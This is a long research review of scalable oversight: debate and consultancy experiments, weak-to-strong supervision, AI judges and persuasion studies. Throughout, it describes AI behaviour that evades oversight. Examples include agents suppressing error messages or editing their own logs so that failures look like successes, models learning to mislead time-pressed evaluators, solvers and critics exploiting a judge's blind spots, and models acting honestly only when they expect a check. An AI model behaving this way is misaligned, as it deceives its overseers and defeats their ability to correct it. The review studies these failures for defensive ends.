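A simple example with made-up values shows how inflation arises. An agent has to install some software, and the attempt works half the time. Success is worth 4 points, doing nothing is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −2. A failure whose message the agent has suppressed is worth −3 because it is harder to repair. The log is empty both after a suppressed failure and when the agent does nothing. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an empty log follows a suppressed failure values that log at 0.2 × −3 = −0.6.

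| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Nothing | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Training therefore favours suppressing errors. Honest logging would look better only if the evaluator put the chance of a concealed failure above two-thirds. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

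More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose another installation always succeeds and leaves no message. It is worth 4 points, but an evaluator who thinks it equally likely that the agent did nothing values the empty log at 2. If the agent instead produces a long log that proves its success, the evaluator values the result at 3, which is the original 4 points minus 1 for having to read the log. Training therefore favours the long log, even though the evaluator would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

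The paper's main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If training selects behaviour that looks best but isn't, that behaviour must show at least one of the two failures when compared with truly optimal behaviour that looks worse. This is because, for any agent, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The trained agent looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the trained agent. It must therefore have higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification.

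Evaluators in this model reason well and know what they want, but they make errors because they don't know how the agent behaves. If the evaluator in the first example knew that this agent always suppresses its errors, an empty log would count as −3 and the agent's apparent value would fall to its true value of 0.5. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner with exact knowledge of the agent's behaviour makes no error on average, though they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

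Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see, but Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback may not reveal what the evaluator values, even if the developers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Two accounts of those values produce the same feedback if their differences cancel out in the evaluator's estimates. For example, if successful installations leave the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. The feedback then also fits an account that puts far too high a value on success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low value on the other kind, and an agent trained on that account would suppress errors.

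In four small simulated cases, standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was ambiguous under their theory.

The evaluator in this model has no debaters to help it. If a second AI system could read the agent's full list of commands and quoted the one that suppresses error messages, the evaluator's suspicion would rise from 20 percent to near certainty, and the agent would no longer benefit from the dishonest habit. Judges in the hidden-story experiments respond in much the same way when an opposing debater shows them a line they could not have found themselves. For supervision of an agent whose conduct is fully on record, these judges are a better stand-in than their artificial restriction suggests.

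The resemblance depends on whether the AI can alter the record. Publishers had printed the stories decades before the debates, so no debater could change them. But an agent that writes its own log, or can switch off the program that keeps it, controls the text its opponent would have to quote from. Checking that a quotation matches the log is then no protection. Developers would have to keep the log where the agent can't reach it, and record enough to include the evidence against the agent.

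The overseer must also understand the line. A programmer immediately understands the command that discards error messages, but a manager who has never used a terminal needs someone to explain it, and might hear two confident but conflicting explanations.

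## Is a weaker AI model a fair stand-in for the human?

Kenton and colleagues' judges were all language models, and so were some of Khan and colleagues'. Researchers often handicap a model instead of a person because experiments with people are slow. One researcher planning sandwiching experiments in 2022 estimated that they usually take several weeks to set up, and that each participant then needs tens of minutes per question. The researcher expected to test a new oversight strategy in a few hours by using a weaker model instead of a person.

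Using a weaker model in place of the human is called artificial sandwiching. It makes experiments easy to repeat, because a model can judge the same question under ten protocols without fatigue or memory of earlier trials affecting the results. Experimenters can't lower a person's general ability, but they can set the ability gap between a model judge and the model it oversees by choosing a larger or smaller judge, or by limiting how much text it can process.

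### What the substitute has to do

Under the researcher's conditions, the weaker model must be unable to do the task alone but good enough to make a real attempt at the human's part. The two models must also have different goals. If they differ only in ability, the weaker one's best strategy is to ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it, so the experiment doesn't test oversight.

Debate meets this last condition automatically when one side has to argue for a wrong answer. Many other ways of helping an overseer have no opponent, so experimenters would have to add the conflict themselves. This may be one reason so many experiments with AI judges are about debate. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the results of those experiments don't generalise to other protocols.

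Someone replying to the 2022 proposal suggested building the conflict into chess. A strong program would advise a weak one, but would occasionally recommend a random move or a losing move that looks harmless to a weak player. The weak program would have to improve without knowing which advice was bad. The researcher wasn't sure that learning from a noisy adviser is a problem specific to AI alignment.

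In another reply, a critic objected that debate leaves out the most interesting part of sandwiching, getting information about what the person wants into the model, because a judge choosing between two given answers has no wishes to convey. The critic suggested giving the small model a hidden goal for the large one to discover, roughly as Zhou and colleagues later did with their simulated website customers.

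The 2022 researcher still planned to prioritize experiments with people. Replacing people with a weaker model gives researchers no practice working with human participants and no experience of the particular ways a model's aims differ from a person's.

### A GPT-2-level supervisor for GPT-4

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used weak models to study whether a strong model can learn a task properly from a supervisor that often gets it wrong.

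The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, and it made many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and, for comparison, separately trained the large model on correct answers. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the smallest was roughly as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

Burns and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap was recovered between the small supervisor's score and the large model's score after training on correct answers. They could measure the higher score directly, whereas Bowman and colleagues had to estimate what experts would score.

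The large models almost always did better than their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they could recover over 40 percent of it if the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. The researchers also had the models predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. Developers use such predictions when training chatbots on human ratings. On this task, the large models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

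Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised typical recovery on the language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest model. None of their methods worked on every task.

The small model in this experiment never receives the large model's work, and it can't get clarification, respond to objections or revise its answers. The experiment therefore shows what might happen when people's mistakes get into the training data, but not how well people with help could judge a strong model's work.

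Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their setup and people supervising a superhuman model. One is that human errors may be easier to imitate. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can predict what a person would think of an answer, even where the person would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator does this. The large models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. The larger they were, the less often they agreed with their supervisor's errors, even though training rewarded agreement. This trend could reverse with human supervisors, because larger models are likely to be better at predicting what people think.

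The other difference is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. GPT-4 had probably read many simple science questions and their answers before the experiment, so even poor labels could bring out what it knew. A superhuman model might know things that appear nowhere in human writing, which could be harder to bring out. To test the role of leakage, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise newer models that had learned from pictures without labels. Those models also did much better than their supervisor, so leakage does not explain the whole effect.

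Both differences would make the results look better than they should. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest models to see whether the results are similar.

### People who label only the easy problems

Burns and colleagues' supervisors label every example, including those they can't judge. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), supervision is reliable but covers only the easy examples. The researchers used competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty, and supplied solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

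A model trained on the easy problems judged whether each step of a solution was right. This evaluator then helped other models with problems of every level, either by scoring many attempted solutions or by supplying the reward during further training. When it scored 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5 percent of 500 test problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with its reward solved 34.0 percent. Training with the evaluator could give better results than some standard methods that used the answers to all five levels.

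This approach gives the model no mistaken human labels on hard problems to imitate. It relies on people knowing which problems are too hard for them, and on correct steps looking much the same in hard problems as in easy ones. Both assumptions are plausible in competition maths, but less so in the safety assessment of a new model, where a reviewer may feel sure about the part that is wrong. Language models had also written the example solutions, so the human contribution was partly simulated.

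### The same debates before people and models

Neither study gave people and weak models the same supervision task, so they can't show whether a weak model responds to help as a person would. Carro and colleagues showed debates to both people and weak models.

They chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten matching pairs of narrower claims. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to believe that in the 1970s the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight. The true claim is that it banned such flights, which held back an existing market. No specialists checked the statements.

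The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses. Participants said which general statement they believed, chose between two narrower claims, and chose again after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. They weren't allowed to look anything up. In each experiment, roughly half first believed the false general statement. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, who defended a true or false claim as assigned.

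In two of the five experiments, people discussed the debate afterwards, either with each other or with two AI models. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after the debate or consultancy, leaving out the effect of those discussions.

| What people saw | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 |
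| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6 | 58.4 |

Only the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent is statistically significant. The group that improved by this amount was also the only one that started well below 50 percent, the score expected from guessing, and a group that starts that low can improve just by becoming less sure of its first answers.

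The individual changes show how much this could matter. Of the 92 people in that group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Nineteen had switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. If the same number of people had switched at random, about 13 or 14 would have switched to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, raising the group's accuracy by about 4 points, a quarter of the actual gain. If everyone had tossed a coin after the debate, accuracy would have risen by only about 9 points, and roughly half of the 38 who started out right would have switched to the wrong answer.

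So the low starting accuracy doesn't explain the whole gain, but it probably makes debate look better than it is. The two groups that later held discussions had read similar debates and answered similar questions, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Accuracy across all three groups rose from about 48 to 59 percent, so 10 points is a fairer estimate of the gain than 16. In the main debate group, people with a false general belief went from 20 to 44 percent, a large improvement but still worse than guessing.

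The comparison with consultancy is more encouraging. Of the 41 people who were right before they questioned a consultant, 18 changed to the wrong answer, compared with 4 of 38 in the main debate group. In the group that went on to talk to AI models, about a quarter did. Having an opposing debater seems to have kept many people from being talked out of the right answer.

### Models that already knew the answers

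The AI judges' results were mixed. The next table gives their accuracy before and after a debate in cases where the researchers hadn't told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 is not significant (p = 0.068), although that model got significantly worse with a consultant, falling from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

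The first five models were hardly handicapped. They could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debaters could mislead them on many more questions than they could correct them on. A person who could already answer 85 percent of the questions would be a poor choice for the non-expert. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between these judges and the debaters was narrow and may partly explain the mixed results.

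They also tried to handicap models by instructing them to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right claim only 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent, but people who actually held false beliefs had improved much more. The models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. A model that stuck to the false claim may have just been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about people who are sincerely mistaken.

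Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a group of people, who have read different things. When people voted in groups of three, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. The same procedure with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain. When seven copies discussed a debate, judges who were right but outnumbered switched to the wrong answer 17 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one only 9 percent of the time. In groups that mixed different models, the figures were 11 and 28 percent.

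### How weak should the judge be?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows why it is difficult to choose weaker AI judges if the best ones are too strong. In its protocol, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, played by the same model, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this protocol with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

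The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic helped. The gain is measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it did its own checking.

| Proposer and judge | Proposer alone | Judge alone | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
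|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7 | 65.2 | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 (not significant) | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 | 53 |

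The range in the first row comes from using two different prompts. The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of the gains, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

The size of the gap between proposer and judge doesn't predict whether debate helps. In both the first and fourth pairs, the proposer solves about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge, but the critic helped only the first judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The two judges who weren't helped had critics no better than themselves, and they tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two, the study can't show how much each condition matters. But an experimenter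 who sets the gap by picking models from a leaderboard may not control what decides whether debate helps.

Using models does let researchers vary the gap between the overseer and the overseen system widely. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. On the usual scale, a player 400 points ahead should score about 91 percent against the weaker one, and a player 800 points ahead about 99 percent. The paper studied four games, including debate and one about backdoors in code. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the best chance at a fixed Elo gap, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

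Some plans have each model oversee a slightly stronger one. Smaller steps make each round of oversight more reliable, but they add rounds that can fail. For example, if each round succeeds 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, all three rounds in a three-round plan succeed only about 73 percent of the time.

### Where a person falls on the scale

To use results like these, a developer would need to know which model resembles a human overseer. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, so Claude Sonnet 4 might have been too close to them and Gemma too far behind. But people improved, even though Carro and colleagues think people were probably the furthest behind.

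Gemma and the human participants may have had different weaknesses. Gemma started with far more correct answers than the people did but finished with fewer. It had some of the knowledge but couldn't make good use of a debate, whereas most adults can follow 600 words about supersonic aircraft even if they know nothing about the subject. Ranking both by general capability hides this difference.

Models resemble people more closely when the experimenter withholds the same information from both. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and AI judges. However, debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 with AI judges, so a researcher using only AI judges would have identified the better protocol but overestimated its advantage for people.

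AI judges are therefore useful for trying out many protocols and for finding out why one works. An experimenter could remove the critic's first message, or tell the judge to check each objection, and repeat the trial hundreds of times. But a failure with AI judges is no reason to give up on a protocol for people, and a success needs repeating with people before anyone relies on it. The most informative trial would give both kinds of judge the same debates and compare their answers question by question, because similar average scores are a coincidence if the judges make different mistakes.

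Sometimes, though, the weaker model is itself the intended overseer. Developers already use models to rate other models' answers during training, and Elasky and colleagues designed their experiment with this use in mind. If a developer plans to use a model as the judge, and that model repeats a critic's claims without checking them, the actual overseer has a flaw, whether or not a person would do the same.

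## Do handicapped overseers make the mistakes that a superhuman AI would exploit?

Two overseers can be equally accurate and still differ a lot in how easily a model could learn to fool them. Suppose Nora and Felix both accept every correct answer a model gives them and 25 percent of its wrong answers. Nora errs at random, so any wrong answer has a one-in-four chance of getting past her. Felix always misses one kind of flaw, say an average distorted by a single extreme value, and catches every other kind. The flaw he misses occurs in a quarter of the model's wrong answers.

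A developer can fix Nora's errors cheaply by having her judge each answer five times and taking the majority verdict. If her five looks are independent, a wrong answer gets through only when she errs at least three times:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.10

Her false acceptances fall from 25 percent to about 10 percent. Felix gives the same verdict all five times, so his stay at 25 percent. Felix's error is systematic, meaning that an overseer makes it whenever a certain kind of case appears.

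Training makes the difference much larger. Suppose a model earns one point for each answer the overseer approves. With Nora, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0.25 on average, whatever the error, so the model can raise its score only by being right more often. With Felix, a wrong answer that contains the flaw he misses earns 1 point, as much as a correct answer, and any other wrong answer earns nothing.

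Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right and can't learn to solve the other 40. Nora and Felix each approve about 70 answers at first. Training on Felix's verdicts could still teach the model to give all 40 wrong answers the kind of flaw he misses, and he would then approve everything. He would go from catching three-quarters of the wrong answers to catching none, although his judgment hadn't changed. His original score depended on which mistakes the model happened to make before training.

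Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random error in their training data. They can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any wrong one. Real overseers fall somewhere between Nora and Felix, and taking the majority of their repeated judgments can make the result worse. If someone misses a certain flaw 60 percent of the time, the majority of five independent judgments will miss it 68 percent of the time.

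### A few errors in unknown places

The theory of debate has the same difficulty. In the prime-counting game, the judge answers only one small question at the end, but the theory holds only if that answer is right. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes the weaker assumption that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

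Under the proposed rule, Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may overwrite up to that fraction of the human's answers, and he chooses which ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of errors Bob could choose, so a false conclusion cannot win by relying on a small group of human mistakes.

The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters might steer them towards strange questions, nearly all from that 1 percent. The same happened to Felix, whose flaw at first accounted for a quarter of the wrong answers and later for all of them.

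A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could measure the fraction when nobody has the true answers. One reply was that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes give better answers to compare against. Another was to raise the allowance for error until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. The respondent conceded that this bases the allowance on what is practical for developers rather than on what is safe.

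### What each handicap hides

Most experiments with handicapped overseers report how many mistakes people made, but few sort them by kind. The design of each handicap gives some idea of which kinds to expect.

When researchers withhold information from overseers, they choose what kind of error the overseers make. A reader who sees only page 3 will miss a flaw on page 7 no matter how often they reread it. But if five readers each see different pages, one of them may find the flaw, so pooling their reports helps.

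Non-experts lack many of the same facts and often share the same popular misconceptions, so adding more overseers may not help much. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the answers of people who had used the assistant, nearly a fifth of the group's most confident exam answers were wrong.

Haste could produce either kind of error. Two people skimming a long text will overlook different lines, but they may also take the same shortcuts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence. In that study, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in a set (34 on average) that other people had written without a time limit.

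The students' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the reference answers and at 0.63 with one another. If the students had erred independently, any two students' verdicts would have correlated at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49), so they were evidently making many of the same mistakes. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests of their own for each program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Most of the students would probably have missed a bug that appeared only on such inputs.

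The errors that handicapped overseers make may not be the ones that matter when people oversee a superhuman AI. Specialists with plenty of time wouldn't believe a popular medical myth or skip over large numbers. They would still make the mistakes that even the best-informed people make, and a superhuman AI trained on their approval would learn to produce those.

Researchers can detect such mistakes only if the reference answer comes from a source other than experts, such as a measurement or a problem built around a known solution.

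### Training a model on hurried approval

Wen and colleagues also measured how people's errors change when a model is trained for approval. Besides the programming task, they gave 35 people questions about the QuALITY stories, with up to three minutes for each. These people could see the story, the model's choice between two answers, and its argument for that choice. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's work on 250 questions, both before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version they were judging.

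Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic stand-ins. For the stories, one stand-in imitated people's verdicts on arguments about them, and another imitated the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For the programs, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, which resembled those the students wrote.

The table gives the percentage of the evaluators' verdicts that were wrong and the percentage of wrong answers they approved. The approval figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

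| Task and stand-in | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. Random mistakes alone would also be unlikely to produce an error rate of 58.5 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. When the researchers rewarded the model for correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

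This looks like what happened to Felix, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that faults in how the model was trained may explain much of the result. The stand-in judges for the story task never saw the story, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. The model saw the stories, but they were cut so short that around 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. On those examples, the model could still learn to sound right even though it had no way to work out the answer.

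Chandna and colleagues repaired these faults in one of the three setups, the one based on chatbot users' preferences. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, with no sign that it was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They then kept the other changes but again shortened the stories for the model and withheld them from the stand-in judge. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which may depend on details of the model and the training.

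They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut off, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a version of the critique titled *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that they had deliberately withheld the story from the stand-in judges to represent people who don't have time to check a long text. This treats lacking time and lacking the text as the same handicap. Someone with three minutes can still look up a suspicious quotation, but a judge without the story can't. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the judges who lacked the story at least had verified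 quotations and opposing debaters.

The model learned from judges who had no access to the story, but it became better at fooling people who had the story and little time. So what works on an overseer with one handicap can also work on an overseer with a different one. The results don't show that a model trained on complete texts would learn the same thing, and the one repaired setup suggests it might not.

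### Training a model on a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a smaller AI model both as the training judge and as the overseer whose errors they measured. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces human ratings with a model's verdicts. The mathematics problems resembled those in a competition for American high-school students. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure results.

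The judge gave eight independent verdicts on every solution, and the solver's reward was the share that were favourable. This should have smoothed out random error. The solver became more accurate at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less. Averaging eight verdicts didn't help because the solver had found kinds of wrong solution that the judge tended to accept.

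In the debate version, a copy of the same model acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong. Its reward is the share of the judge's verdicts that go against the solver. The solver and critic both learn during training, while the judge stays the same. The table shows the highest accuracy the solver reached on problems it hadn't trained on.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
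| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with debate | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

Debate reached 74.7 percent accuracy, recovering 45 percent of the gap between the best result with the judge alone (72.6 percent) and the best result with the answer key (77.3 percent). Sandwiching uses a different gap. This one is under five points wide, so an improvement of about two points looks large as a share of it. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy with debate staying near its peak. Without debate, a developer would have to stop training at the right moment to get 72.6 percent, and wouldn't know when that was without an answer key.

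They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solver exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and when the solver could also reply to the critic, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the normal judge and a critic alone. An extra round had made no difference with the normal judge, so a protocol that doesn't help one overseer may still help a weaker one.

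The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote much longer messages over time until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this exploitation here, but they also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

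A word limit is an obvious remedy once someone has noticed that the judge prefers long messages. People overseeing a superhuman AI would also have to deal with preferences that nobody has noticed. Even in this experiment, a critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the verdict in the answer key improved only slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones itself.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar design. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate made the solver in that study more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training and they restricted how long it could reason.

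Both used an AI judge, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a model overseeing a similar model may fail differently from a person overseeing a superhuman one. The experiment is good evidence that training can find an overseer's systematic errors and that an opponent can slow this down, but it can't show which errors people would make.

### People who are easy to fool and people who aren't

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that training on the approval of people with impaired judgment would increasingly reward the conditions that make their oversight ineffective. It recommends checking approval against independent measures of how good the oversight is. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AI, described one such check in comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal.

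Yudkowsky asked how people can use a system that searches for outputs more cleverly than they can without ending up with outputs that fool them. He suggested building a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, in a field where others who are harder to fool can check its work. He considered this a different project from the medical example, which aimed to draw out what a model already knows.

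In Cotra's example, the checkers know more than the overseers, but here they only have to be harder to fool. Both groups might have the same schooling and the same hour to read an explanation, but the overseers would tend to believe fluent nonsense and the checkers wouldn't. The researchers would develop their oversight method with the overseers, then have the checkers count the falsehoods the overseers accepted. This count would be a more direct measure than average accuracy of how far the system exploits people's errors.

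Researchers running debate experiments have often removed the weaker judges, as Parrish and colleagues and Khan and colleagues did. Those judges would have been more useful for Yudkowsky's test than the ones the researchers kept. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability either, but they suggest doing so in future work.

The test works only if the system isn't capable enough to fool the checkers. Otherwise, the checkers will miss the falsehoods that matter most. Researchers must also limit how many methods they try. If the checkers wrongly pass a bad method 5 percent of the time, and the researchers try 20 bad methods, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). Choosing methods by the checkers' verdicts also gradually makes those verdicts another target for optimization.

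Yudkowsky's last condition was that the system must not expect people who are harder to fool to check its answers. A system that expects such checks has a reason to be honest with everyone during the test, so its honesty is weak evidence of what it would do if only gullible people were overseeing it.

This condition is doubtful for current models, which often recognise when they are in a test. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can infer who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could also pick up details of a test from clues that no human reviewer would think to check. Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that AI sellers behaved somewhat differently when told that someone might be monitoring them, but this doesn't show how models behave when they work that out for themselves.

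A model might recognise that a conversation is an artificial test without guessing that a physician will read it afterwards. But a capable model might guess that too, because researchers have been publishing descriptions of sandwiching since 2021 and models train on much of what people publish.

If the model expects a check by people who are harder to fool than the gullible group, good results become much harder to interpret than bad ones. If it fools the gullible group anyway, it has still shown that it can. But if it is honest with them, that might be because it expects the check. A superhuman AI overseen by people would have no reason to expect one, since nobody would be harder to fool than its overseers.

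Researchers could reduce this problem by having the checkers examine samples of ordinary use, where the model has fewer clues that anyone is testing it. But the researchers would then lose control over the questions, and they often would not have an answer key.

### Overseers up against a better persuader

The usual handicaps vary what overseers know, how long they have and what they can see, but not how easily they are fooled, which is what Yudkowsky's test varies. That omission matters because AI systems can now persuade people better than human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people.

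In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
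| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

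People who knew more about the issue were only a little better protected. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among them and 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little. Choosing non-experts as overseers is therefore unlikely to reproduce the effect of a much more persuasive AI, although someone can know more than most survey participants and still know far less than a specialist.

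Participants also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true. If people rating a model's answers react the same way, training on their approval will reward adding claims regardless of accuracy. That would be a systematic error, and giving the raters a textbook or another hour might not correct it.

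The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages about as long as the coached debaters' and wait about as long before replying. It then made around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the debaters. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each one mattered.

Many experiments with handicapped overseers, including those by Carro and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues, also keep the debaters' messages short. These limits may have removed much of the persuasive advantage that a superhuman AI would have if it could give people a 300-page assessment. Success in these experiments is therefore better evidence for oversight with similar length limits than for oversight without them.

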